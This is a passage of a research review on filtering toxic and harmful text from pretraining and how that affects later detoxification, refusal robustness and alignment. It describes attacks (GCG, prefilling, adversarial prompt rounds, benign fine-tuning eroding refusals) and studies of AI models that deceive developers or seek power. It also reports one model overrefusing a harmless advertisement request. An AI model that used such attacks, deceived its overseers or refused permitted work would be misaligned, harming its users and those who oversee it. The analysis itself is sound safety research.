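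Filtering also left less text to train on. Every model trained for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens, so those with strictly filtered corpora must have trained on many documents more than once. The smaller corpora could explain some of the drop in toxicity detection, but not why the model trained without the least toxic text detected toxicity better than the unfiltered model, which had more data. That model's results fit the findings of Li and colleagues, since a higher share of toxic text again went with better detection and more toxic output.

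The study recommends that developers favour detection during pretraining, because later methods can curb toxic output. Li and colleagues made a similar argument two years later, but the study did not test the idea by detoxifying any of its models. Two of its models would suit such a test, one trained on C4 with the swearing left in and the other on C4 filtered with the word list. Steering both would show whether the milder filter makes a model easier to detoxify, which a developer choosing a filter would want to know.

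### Why quality filtering raised toxic output

The same researchers also filtered C4 with a quality classifier, which favours text that resembles Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Toxic output rose by 7% to 11%, depending on the threshold, although one might expect such text to be politer. These figures average the relative changes in three tests.

Part of the reason may be that quality scores don't measure politeness. In both corpora, highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than mildly toxic ones. Books ranked near the top of the Pile for quality and also contained the most profanity and sexual content. Removing badly written pages therefore leaves a larger share of well-written but coarse text. But this explanation is incomplete, because removing the highest-quality text from C4 also raised toxic output, by about 10%.

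Some of the effect is probably noise. The researchers trained each model only once, and they report two conflicting sets of results for the model trained on unfiltered C4. On prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of its continuations are toxic in one set and 3.4% in the other. The quality results use the lower figure. With the other set as the baseline, the largest rise shrinks from 11% to about 6%. A small rise still seems likely, because all four quality filters increased toxic output on both toxic and harmless prompts.

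### Filtering followed by detoxification

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, ran the most directly relevant experiment. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, this time with the word list applied, and on three versions filtered further by Perspective toxicity score. Removing documents that scored above 0.2 left 85% of them, a cutoff of 0.1 left 57%, and a cutoff of 0.05 left 22%. These cutoffs are very strict. Only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more, so most of the removed text was probably harmless.

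They then applied two methods during text generation. The simpler one is an output filter. The model generates up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picks the first one it rates as almost certainly non-toxic, or the least toxic of the four if none qualifies.

The other method, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), is closer to activation steering. It uses a linear classifier trained to detect toxicity from the model's final activations. At each token, PPLM computes how to change the activations to lower the classifier's toxicity score, and shifts them in that direction in 15 small steps. The shift therefore depends on the text, unlike in inference-time intervention. A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones.

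The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. Each cell lists the results for toxic prompts, harmless prompts and no prompt, in that order. Welbl and colleagues tried PPLM only on the unfiltered model and the most strictly filtered one.

| Later method | Unfiltered C4 | Filtered at 0.2 | Filtered at 0.1 | Filtered at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 / 44 / 16 | 63 / 28 / 9 | 56 / 20 / 11 | 41 / 17 / 4 |
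| Output filter | 31 / 5 / 1 | 16 / 2 / 1 | 13 / 2 / 1 | 8 / 1 / 1 |
| PPLM | 76 / 25 / 5 | – | – | 37 / 9 / 1 |
| PPLM and output filter | 23 / 3 / 1 | – | – | 8 / 1 / 0 |

With either kind of prompt, the filtered model was less toxic than the unfiltered one in every combination, and without a prompt it was equally toxic or less toxic. Welbl and colleagues repeated the evaluation with continuations of up to 100 tokens instead of 20 and found one exception. With the output filter and no prompt, the model filtered at 0.1 wrote something toxic in 2% of cases and the unfiltered model in 0%.

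The effects of filtering and later detoxification added up in this experiment, as one would naively expect. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, because the two experiments cover different ranges of toxicity in the training data. Welbl and colleagues removed text from C4, while Li and colleagues used unfiltered C4 as their clean baseline and added 4chan to it. Perhaps a model trained on C4 learns enough toxicity to reproduce it but too little to represent it distinctly, in which case either removing toxic text or adding more could help. Testing this would require training models across the whole range and applying the same steering method to each, which nobody has done.

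The output filter also provides little evidence about the proposed mechanism, because it uses a separate classifier to recognise toxic text and so gains nothing from a clearer representation of toxicity inside the model. PPLM does use the model's own activations, and it reduced the rate of toxic output by a similar proportion in both models. The reduction was about a tenth on toxic prompts and nearly half on harmless ones.

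Two details support the idea that filtering makes toxicity harder to detect in a model's activations. The PPLM classifier performed worse on the activations of the most strictly filtered model, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.73 against 0.78. Welbl and colleagues also chose a larger step size for that model, 25 instead of 15, after trying various settings on each. The larger step may have compensated for a less accurate direction. Any such handicap was much smaller than the benefit of starting at 41% instead of 87%.

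### The price of the filters

Lower toxicity counts as easier detoxification only when the models being compared have the same loss, and the filtered models did not. The table shows cross-entropy loss on Wikipedia articles and on two groups of C4 documents, and accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The last row is for a smaller model trained on unfiltered C4.

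| Model | Loss: Wikipedia | Loss: C4 scored below 0.1 | Loss: C4 scored 0.5 or more | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1.4B | 2.87 | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.93 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.97 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 3.14 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417M | 3.19 | 2.55 | 2.91 | 41.9% |

A higher loss on toxic documents is mostly intended, but the strictest filter also raised the model's loss on Wikipedia to about that of a model with less than a third as many parameters. The PPLM results compare the unfiltered model only with this much weaker model, so they don't show which corpus is better at equal loss.

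The evidence for filtering pretraining text is stronger at a threshold of 0.2. This filter raised the loss on harmless C4 text by only 0.03 and on Wikipedia by 0.06. With output filtering, it roughly halved the rate of toxic continuations on toxic prompts, from 31% to 16%. The unfiltered model might have matched that rate by choosing from more than four continuations, but every answer would have taken more computation.

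Filtering affected some demographic groups more than others, which the average loss does not show. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss more on sentences about women. Among four American ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had a lower loss than text about European Americans before filtering, but its loss rose the most. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English than in white-aligned English (a loss of 5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the gap. This is probably because Perspective scores 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones.

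An output filter can do similar damage with almost no effect on loss. Welbl and colleagues show that if a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token on a text of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n

Suppose a filter accepted only one in a hundred million texts about women. On a 200-token text, the loss would rise by at most 18.4/200, or about 0.09. The model would almost never write about women, yet its loss would rise no more than it does under moderate steering. The formula does not apply directly to steering, which is a different kind of intervention, but the example is a good reason to check what steered models still write about, as well as their loss.

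### Filtering from the start or fine-tuning later

Experiments can also test whether exposure matters by varying when the model stops learning from toxic text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using 124-million-parameter models and 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, a classifier trained on comments collected by Jigsaw, and discarded the documents with the highest average scores. They repeated the remaining documents so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

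The filtered model wrote much less toxic text than the ordinary one. After fine-tuning, it also scored slightly lower on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, averaging 71.0 against 72.1. The most effective method kept the toxic text but tagged every sentence as good or bad, which cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

Korbak and colleagues also tested the models with adversarial prompts. A separate language model wrote sentence beginnings meant to draw out offensive text. The researchers scored the responses, then gave the most successful prompts back to the attacking model as examples for the next round. Over ten rounds, the filtered model remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity kept rising without levelling off. Unlike the GCG attack on Li and colleagues' models, this attack was designed specifically to elicit toxic text. However, neither model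 had been detoxified, so the result shows only that filtering alone gives some protection.

Korbak and colleagues took ordinary models after 50% or 90% of pretraining and spent the remaining tokens on one of five methods, including filtering and tagging. None of these models matched the one trained with tags from the beginning, and the later the switch, the worse the result. The researchers conclude that training a model to avoid undesirable behaviour from the start works better than letting it learn the behaviour and then training it to unlearn it.

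Korbak and colleagues tested something different from the 4chan experiment, although their conclusion seems to conflict with its result. Their best model saw as much toxic text as the others, but it had labels showing which text was toxic. They did not apply the same detoxification to a filtered model and an ordinary one after pretraining.

In an earlier experiment, filtering late in training worked almost as well as filtering from the start. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short racist and nationalist statements and used a language model to estimate how likely each one was to follow a given document. They removed the documents that made such statements most likely. This filter and a word list together removed 3.7% of the corpus. On a 0-to-1 measure of worst-case toxicity, models with 355 million parameters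 scored 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with the word list alone, and 0.78 with both filters. Training the word-list model further on the fully filtered text, for about a twelfth as many steps as pretraining, lowered its score to 0.80.

Ngo and colleagues also had people label a sample of the documents. The labelers judged 9% of those in the most suspect tenth of the corpus to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Another 6% of the suspect documents discussed or opposed harmful views, and most of the remainder were harmless. Filtering therefore removed far more ordinary writing than hate speech, and the model's lower toxicity may partly come from training on less text about politics.

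### How far the Perspective scores can be trusted

All these groups except Korbak and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, as did Li and colleagues. Welbl and colleagues checked Perspective's scores by having at least three people rate each of 300 continuations from each of their models and combinations of methods. On average, the human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, and the two ranked the methods in largely the same order. The main finding, that models trained on filtered text write less toxic text, therefore does not depend on the classifier.

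Individual scores were much less reliable, particularly after strong detoxification. Once a model wrote little toxic text, most of its high-scoring texts were false alarms. For example, a description of a pale ale with fennel pollen scored 0.90. The correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.30 for the most strictly filtered one, and 0.17 when that model also had an output filter. Some of that decline is expected, because there was less real toxicity left to rank.

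Within one study, these false alarms make the least toxic model look worse than it is. They matter little when the scores are far apart, as with 87% and 41%. But near zero, they make one- or two-point differences meaningless, including the one case where a filtered model came out behind. They may also account for some of the 2.63 points that the most strongly steered 4chan model still scored on ToxiGen.

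Words for minority groups cause many of the false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unfiltered model's continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

These errors can make filtering, like steering, look more effective than it is. If the filter removes harmless pages about gay people, the model writes about gay people less often and gets lower toxicity scores without being any less abusive. This could have happened wherever researchers used Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the output, as Welbl and colleagues did for their training filters. Their human ratings show that at least part of the benefit was real. *A Pretrainer's Guide* used Perspective for both purposes without human ratings,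 so the size of its effect is less certain.

Human ratings also differed from Perspective's scores on dialect. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts. By Perspective's scores, the strictest filter cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 72% to 22% for tweets in African American English and from 59% to 14% for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects, before and after filtering. But they rated only 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, so they could have missed a modest difference.

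Perspective has also changed over time. Pozzobon and colleagues showed in 2023 that results from such closed services are not reproducible, as both *A Pretrainer's Guide* and Arnett and colleagues note. These changes don't distort comparisons within a study if the researchers score all their models at about the same time. *A Pretrainer's Guide* did most of its filtering and scoring within a short period.

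Differences between studies can be larger than the effects of interest. Welbl and colleagues trained their unfiltered model on C4 without swearing, while *A Pretrainer's Guide* trained its unfiltered model on C4 with swearing. Despite the swearing in its data, the second model produced toxic continuations slightly less often, for 85% of toxic prompts and 42% of harmless ones, compared with 87% and 44% for the first. The studies also used different models and methods of choosing each next word, so the cause could be any of these differences or Perspective itself.

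Even the toxic shares reported for the two corpora are hard to reconcile. In *A Pretrainer's Guide*, 24.2% of the text in C4 scores above 0.5, and the word list removes 21.4% of the text. Even if all the removed text scored above 0.5, the remaining 2.8% would make up 3.6% of what was left. Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of documents in C4 after the word list scored 0.5 or more. Toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average, so they would make up around 1.5% of the text, still less than half of 3.6%. The groups may have used different versions of Perspective or split long documents differently. The same 0.5 threshold may therefore remove much more text in one paper than in another.

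After Perspective closes at the end of December, researchers won't be able to score new controls for these experiments in the original way. This includes the controls missing from the 4chan study, which are models trained on extra clean text or on a non-toxic forum. Researchers who kept their models' outputs can still score old and new outputs together with another classifier. They could then compare models within a study, but couldn't compare the new scores with published ones.

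Researchers can run Detoxify on their own computers, so it doesn't change without notice. But it was trained on comments labelled under the same definition of toxicity that Perspective uses, so it may share some of Perspective's errors. Arnett and colleagues offer a different kind of replacement, an open classifier called Celadon. They trained it on more than 600,000 passages that another language model had rated from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of discrimination. They built it for historical texts because a classifier made for the web did badly on them, giving higher scores to passages with many capital letters or words such as "army". Celadon has no category for plain rudeness, so a model whose output is rude but neither violent nor discriminatory could score well on Celadon and badly on Perspective.

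## Safety-trained 1.7B models with and without harmful text

In two studies, overlapping teams at Carnegie Mellon University pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of one corpus, trained them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on maths problems to see whether they would still refuse. After this fine-tuning, a model pretrained on only the safest text complied with somewhat more harmful requests than one pretrained on the unfiltered corpus. Models whose pretraining included rewritten harmful text complied with fewer than either.

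Like the GCG test on the 4chan models, both studies report attack success rates, which measure compliance with harmful requests and not toxicity. The classifier counts an answer as a successful attack only if it is a clear and substantial example of the requested harm. Familiarity with harmful text might help more with refusals than with toxicity, because a model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones to refuse them, whereas it could avoid rudeness by being polite to everyone. Neither study measured toxic language, so they bear on the 4chan experiment only indirectly.

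### Scoring and rewriting the harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model called SafeLM on a mixture of educational web pages, mathematics, programming questions and synthetic text. They scored the web pages for safety from 0 to 5, giving each page the highest score that applied to it.

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe |
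| 1 | Mild profanity, mentions of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, medical or financial advice without a disclaimer |
| 3 | Stereotypes, insults to social groups, non-graphic sex |
| 4 | Slurs, conspiracy theories, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts |

The scale covers much more than toxic language, and a page of tax tips can score as high as a page with a minor insult. Maini and colleagues scored pages in bulk with a general language model and a smaller classifier, whose training examples included posts from 4chan, statements from ToxiGen and toxic comments from Jigsaw. They kept the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful pages but also gives more harmless pages a score above 0.

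They then turned the harmful pages into four kinds of training data:

- **Rewritten text.** A language model, Llama 3.1-8B, rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as textbook chapters, podcasts, conversations and so on, explaining why the subject was sensitive. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a talk between a parent and a child about what lynchings were.
- **Refusals.** Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one person makes a harmful request and the other politely declines and gives a reason.
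- **Moral education.** The same dialogues became articles about the ethical point behind the refusal.
- **Harm tags.** A special token marks unsafe passages, inserted at random positions that make up 5% of the passage. As described, this method keeps the original wording and only labels it.

The rewritten text alone comes to more than 100 billion tokens. SafeLM's pretraining used 600 billion, so text that explains harm could make up a large part of the data.

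The tags also make a new way of generating text possible, which Maini and colleagues call SafeBeam. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers at once and extends the most probable ones. SafeBeam adds a check for harm. For a partial answer y and a possible next token t, it computes

probability: log p(y, t) = log p(y) + log p(t | y)

risk: p(harm tag | y, t)

A candidate's risk is the probability that the harm tag would come next. SafeBeam discards the half of the candidates with the highest risk, then keeps the most probable of those that remain. Like activation steering, it uses what the model has learned about harm to direct the output, but it does not change the activations. Because the test is relative, half of the candidates pass even if all are harmful, and half are discarded even if all are harmless.

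### Attack success after benign fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues tested the models at three stages. Right after pretraining, they gave the models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The model pretrained on the raw mixture completed them 44% of the time, and a safety-pretrained one 11%. They then instruction-tuned the models on general conversations plus two safety datasets and tested them on four standard sets of harmful requests. Last, they fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and repeated the requests.

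The last step is to train each model on GSM8K and test whether it still refuses. This training has nothing to do with safety, and an ordinary customer might do something like it. If a model stops refusing afterwards, its refusals weren't very robust.

Maini and colleagues describe all the models as having near-zero attack success rates before the maths training. That seems too low for the raw model, since they also write that its rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8%, which implies that it started at about 10%. The table shows the rates after the maths training. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

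| Pretraining data | Attack success after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Raw mixture | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten text | 33.6% |
| + refusals | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + harm tags | about 8% |

The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but moral education lowered the rate by only 5.1 points, less than rewriting (10.2) or refusals (8.5). Each of the three steps cut the remaining rate by a similar proportion, between a fifth and a quarter. A different order of steps might have given a different ranking.

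The tags more than halved the remaining rate, to 8%. That figure presumably comes from SafeBeam, the generation method the tags are meant for, so part of the drop may come from that method. SafeBeam differs from ordinary sampling by using beam search and a check for harm, and a run with plain beam search would separate their effects.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tags only during instruction tuning, after ordinary pretraining, which left attack success at about 30%. They compare this with 8% and conclude that the tags must come early. But the 8% model seems to have also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so 38.8% is the better baseline for the late tags. Compared with that baseline, the late tags helped a little.

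Over the three stages, the raw model went from 44% to about 10% and then back to 38.8%, most of the way to where it began. The 44% comes from different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but the pattern fits the earlier assumption that the 4chan models would return to their original toxicity if their detoxification failed.

Fine-tuning on maths doesn't always do this much damage. In *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025), Llama3-8B had a harmfulness score of only 2.2 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, all from GSM8K. The score was 16.2 when a tenth of the examples were harmful prompts and 71.3 when half were. The steep losses in SafeLM's comparison models may therefore be partly due to their small size or their particular safety training.

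### How firm is the result for the safest text?

In this experiment, the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% most resembles the 4chan result. Maini and colleagues explain it by saying that a model never exposed to unsafe patterns does not learn how to respond to them.

The two models probably trained on the same total amount of text, though the paper doesn't give separate token counts for them. The model card for the released version, locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B*, lists 600 billion tokens. The same figure appears in the names of several other variants in the research group's collection of models and datasets, *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*. Nothing indicates whether the safest-only model had to repeat pages to reach that total.

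The safest-only and raw training data didn't cover the same topics. Dropping every page that scores above 0 also removes medical and legal advice, passing references to politics and religion, and whatever the two scorers flagged by mistake. The safest-only model may comply more often because it was trained on less text about the subjects of the requests, rather than because it lacks examples of harm. It isn't a weaker model in general, though. It averaged 42.7% on nine standard benchmarks, against 42.8% for the raw model. DeepMind's strictest filter, by contrast, made the model much worse at ordinary text.

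Chance is harder to rule out. The paper reports no repeated training runs, and the model card gives a single random seed. Nor does the paper give the number of requests behind each percentage, but the group's test for base models has 990 prompts. With about 1,000 requests, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.388 × 0.612/1000 + 0.438 × 0.562/1000) ≈ 0.022

and the 95% interval would be 5.0 ± 4.3 points. So the gap is probably more than luck in the choice of requests, but only just, and this leaves out any variation between training runs. Repeating only the instruction tuning and the maths, with several seeds each, would take a few hours per run and would show how much of the gap comes from those two stages. The fall from 38.8% to 20.0% is far too large for this kind of error to explain.

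Training on the raw mixture is also only mild exposure to harmful text. Its web pages come from FineWeb-Edu, which selects for educational content, and most of them score 0. Filtering out the rest removes a limited amount of text, much of it only slightly unsafe, whereas the 4chan experiment added billions of tokens of far more hostile text.

### A retest by another group

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own pretraining method in *Beyond Safe Data*, and also compared the released SafeLM with an ordinary model of the same architecture. Both of these models had been safety-trained, and both refused nearly all direct harmful requests.

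SafeLM had no consistent advantage under attack. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first few characters of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. Under this attack, SafeLM complied with 61% of harmful requests and the ordinary model with 64%. Under the GCG attack, SafeLM complied more often than the ordinary model on one set of requests (25% against 21%) and less often on another (24% against 36%). After fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, both models complied with more than 75% of requests, and SafeLM complied with more than 60% even with SafeBeam.

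SafeLM also refused too often. Li, Tang and colleagues rated 89% of its answers to harmless requests as helpful, compared with 94% for the ordinary model. It declined to write an advertisement for nappies, saying it couldn't promote products, especially for children. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem in their test, which used harmless requests that sound harmful.

This comparison is uncontrolled, because SafeLM had six times as much pretraining and different instruction data, and the judge counted even a tendency to comply as a success. But it suggests that the low rate after GSM8K is a poor guide to how well the model withstands someone trying to break it.

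### When the harmful text enters pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same architecture and safety data but varied when they introduced the safety data. Three models switched from safe-only text to a mixture with the rewritten text and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of their 600 billion tokens, and a fourth never switched. They ran the schedules with and without harm tags, and tested the models at the same three stages.

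The table lists the starting points that gave the lowest attack success. Ordinary decoding here means picking each token at random from the ten most probable ones, in proportion to their probability.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After GSM8K | about 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

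Under ordinary decoding, the safe-only model was the least safe of the four after pretraining. Sam and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with both the 4chan study and SafeLM. The support is weaker than it looks, because they did not train a model on the raw mixture. The other three models were trained on refusals during pretraining and the safe-only model was not, which could explain why it came last, whether or not exposure to harmful text helps. The result also isn't an independent check on SafeLM, since the two teams overlap and used the same data.

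The error bars on these results show variation over "5 seeds", which appears to mean five samples of text from one trained model. The appendix describes averaging over five samples, and the paper calls the SafeBeam results deterministic, which they would not be if each came from five separate pretraining runs. One pretraining run took 32 H100 chips for six or seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours, which would explain why nobody repeated it. With apparently only one run per model, small differences between a start at 20% and one at 60% shouldn't carry much weight.

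Sam and colleagues also point out that their design does not hold the amount of each kind of text constant. A model that starts at 0% trains on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion. The early start's advantage under SafeBeam could therefore come from more practice with the tags rather than from the timing. Under ordinary decoding, however, the models that started later did better despite seeing less safety data, so more safety data can't explain their advantage.

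The GCG result reverses the usual pattern for SafeBeam. The researchers optimised each adversarial string on the model itself to make its answer begin with "Sure", and they don't describe adapting the attack to SafeBeam. Under ordinary decoding, attack success hardly depended on timing, and Li and colleagues' test of GCG on the 4chan models was inconclusive too. The safe-only model is also a poor comparison for SafeBeam, because it had no tags in pretraining and the probability it gives to a tag therefore carries little information about harm.

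### Recognising harm and acting on it

Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web pages, using each model's final-layer activations. They trained the probes on 500 pages of each kind, labeled by safety score. Without tags, the probes worked slightly better the earlier the safety data entered pretraining. This effect was larger with tags.

The models that started at 0% had the activations that best separated harm, and they were also the safest under SafeBeam. Under ordinary decoding, however, the safest base models were those that started later and had less separable activations. This is what one would expect if a clear internal representation of harm helps mainly when a later method uses it. Li and colleagues make nearly the same argument about steering the 4chan models, and this result is the best support for it in either 1.7B study.

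This is only partial support. The model practises predicting the tag, which is a label, so better separation may come from the label rather than from contact with harmful text. Each schedule also had only one training run, so four points that line up are weak evidence of a correlation.

### Exposure or explanation

Of the models trained without the original pages, the raw model beat only the safest-only one. If contact with harmful text mattered most, it should have beaten them all. The rewritten text appears to have replaced the original pages in the mixture, and the model trained on it did 5 points better than the raw model after GSM8K. Adding refusals and moral education increased the lead to 19 points. These models learned about lynchings, fraud and other harmful subjects from text that explained what was wrong with them, and this worked better than training on unedited web text.

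This suggests that explanation matters more than exposure, at least for refusing harmful requests, but the improvement could have other causes. The refusal dialogues train the behaviour that the test measures, so their benefit is weak evidence of what a model needs to know about harm. The rewritten text comes from a safety-trained language model, and SafeLM may have picked up that model's cautious manner along with the explanations. Rewriting an equal number of harmless pages with the same prompts would test this. If attack success fell just as far, the cautious manner would explain the improvement.

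Only the harm tags keep the original harmful text, and the model trained with them did best. Exposure could therefore help a good deal when the text is labelled, as it did when Korbak and colleagues tagged toxic sentences in the training data for their much smaller models. Maini and colleagues added the tags on top of all the other treatments, so their main comparison can't isolate the effect of labelled text.

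The models for a better comparison may already exist. Three checkpoints in locuslab's collection, one for each stage of testing, appear from their names to come from a model pretrained on the raw mixture with tags. Comparing them with the untagged raw model under the same decoding would show how much tags help when the text isn't rewritten. Scoring both on RealToxicityPrompts would show whether any benefit extends to toxic language.

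A second group, dlab-spp, may soon provide an independent check on the safe-only result. Its *filtered-1.7b-base* has the same architecture and was pretrained on about 100 billion tokens, with the training loss switched off for documents labelled unsafe. The group has released an instruction-tuned version and ten pretraining checkpoints, but no results yet.

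## Larger models and other kinds of harmful text

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the 4chan experiment at any model size. Several later papers on safety in pretraining cite it, but their new evidence comes from other kinds of harmful text. The closest parallel is a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems, and the results partly agree with those of Li and colleagues. For dangerous knowledge, such as virology, the evidence mostly favours filtering it out of the pretraining data, although an attacker can undo the effect quite easily.

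### Why size might matter

There are two reasons to expect toxic text to help larger models less. Wider models have more dimensions in which to keep toxicity apart from other concepts, and larger models train on much more text. The 10% mixture contained about 2 billion tokens from 4chan, and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains that much similar text if only 0.02% of its tokens are of that kind. If a model needs a certain number of toxic examples to form a usable direction, a large model trained on lightly filtered web text probably has enough already.

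That argument fails if the share of toxic text matters rather than the amount. The toy experiment with Markov chains changed both at once, so it can't settle this. *No Safe Dose* (2026) separates them for image generators. It compares models trained on datasets with the same share of unsafe images, 1.2%, but with 96,000, 12,000 or 1,200 such images. Above roughly a million training images, the amount of unsafe output depended on the share of unsafe images, not the count. With about 8 million images, a share of 1.2% led to unsafe output 20.6% of the time, and output became steadily less safe as the share rose to 5% and 9.6%. But these results measure how much harmful output a model produces before detoxification. The amount of data a model needs to represent a concept clearly could follow a different rule.

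Li, Tang and colleagues, who retested SafeLM, provide some evidence on how recognition of harm changes with model size. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits the corpus into segments of about 100 words and inserts a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" from a small classifier after each one. They compared models that had these verdicts in both pretraining and post-training with models that had them only in post-training, at four sizes from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

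At 1.7 billion parameters, adding the verdicts to pretraining raised the share of unsafe answers that the model recognised from 80% to 91%. Models trained without the verdicts improved rapidly with size but still recognised a smaller share at 4 billion parameters. All the models trained on the same underlying text, so these results are evidence about the verdicts, not about exposure to harmful text. But if the benefit of exposure follows the same pattern, it would be smaller in a large model than it was in the 4chan study.

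In the same experiment, when an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, the 1.7B model trained without any verdicts complied with 64% of requests. The rate was 65% with verdicts only in pretraining, 18% with verdicts only in post-training, and 7% with verdicts in both. Learning to label harm in pretraining helped only after post-training had taught the model to use the labels.

### Text about misaligned AI in 6.9B models

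Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models on about 550 billion tokens, about 27 times as much text as the clean model in the 4chan study. They varied what the corpus contained about AI systems. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI by dropping 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For others, they kept the natural discussion and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either badly or well. The bad actions include deceiving developers and seeking power.

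They then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tested the models on situations with two possible actions, one aligned with the developers' intentions and one misaligned. The table shows the percentage of situations in which the models chose the misaligned action. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
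|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Natural amount | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Natural + misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Natural + misaligned AI, last 9% of training | 67.2 | 44.6 |
| Natural + misaligned AI, final 1 billion tokens | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Natural + aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Mostly removed + aligned AI, throughout | 4.2 | 15.6 |

The first three rows look like the 4chan result. The model with extra misaligned examples throughout pretraining started out worse than the filtered and natural models and ended up better than both. It also had the lowest rate of the three, 19%, on situations the researchers had written no documents about, so it had not simply memorised scenarios. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier to target later, as Li and colleagues proposed.

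Two differences make the comparison with the natural model less reliable. That model came from an earlier project, while the researchers trained the others themselves, and it had the strongest tendency to choose an answer by its position. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so choosing by position moves a score towards 50%. If the natural model chose by position on about 35% of questions and otherwise behaved like the exposed model, it would score 35%, which matches its actual score. Tice and colleagues describe the position bias as small, so it probably explains only part of the gap between the two models.

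The exposed model leads the filtered model, which is a better comparison, by only 4 points. Each model comes from a single pretraining run, and the published error bars cover only differences in prompt wording, so another seed might well change that lead. The post-training data mostly concerned misuse and toxicity rather than deception or power-seeking, much as the DPO data in the 4chan study didn't target toxicity. More relevant data might have helped the filtered model, whose score barely changed.

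The timing of exposure made a large difference. Post-training lowered the misalignment of the two late-exposed models by 23 and 28 points, about as much as it did for the model exposed throughout (24). But the late-exposed models started so much higher that they ended up more misaligned than all the others. They had seen only about a tenth as many misaligned documents, so the amount of exposure doesn't explain their worse result. Adding toxic text to an existing model is far cheaper than pretraining a new one, but it might make the model more toxic without making it easier to detoxify.

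Examples of good behaviour worked better than either exposure to bad behaviour or filtering. When the corpus included those examples, also removing the natural discussion of AI made no clear difference after post-training (15.6% against 13.2%). The examples still discuss misbehaviour, often by describing an AI that considers the harmful action and explaining why it chose the other one. SafeLM's rewritten web pages similarly explained what was wrong with harmful text.

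Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could steer the filtered, natural and exposed models away from misaligned answers and compare them at equal loss without any new pretraining. They could also measure the models' toxicity after steering, although Tice and colleagues did not directly vary the amount of abusive language.

### What developers do

Most developers remove some harmful text but leave a good deal in. Sam and colleagues describe the usual practice as simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading developers use basic filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Olmo 3 and Apertus developers report filters that fit this description.

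These choices are weak evidence about which approach works better. A company may filter for legal reasons, to protect its reputation or to improve the quality of the text, and none of these documents compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one after the same detoxification. Developers on either side might also filter only mildly. One who thinks toxic text helps has no reason to add more if the corpus still has plenty, and one who thinks it does harm may rely on later training to suppress its effects.

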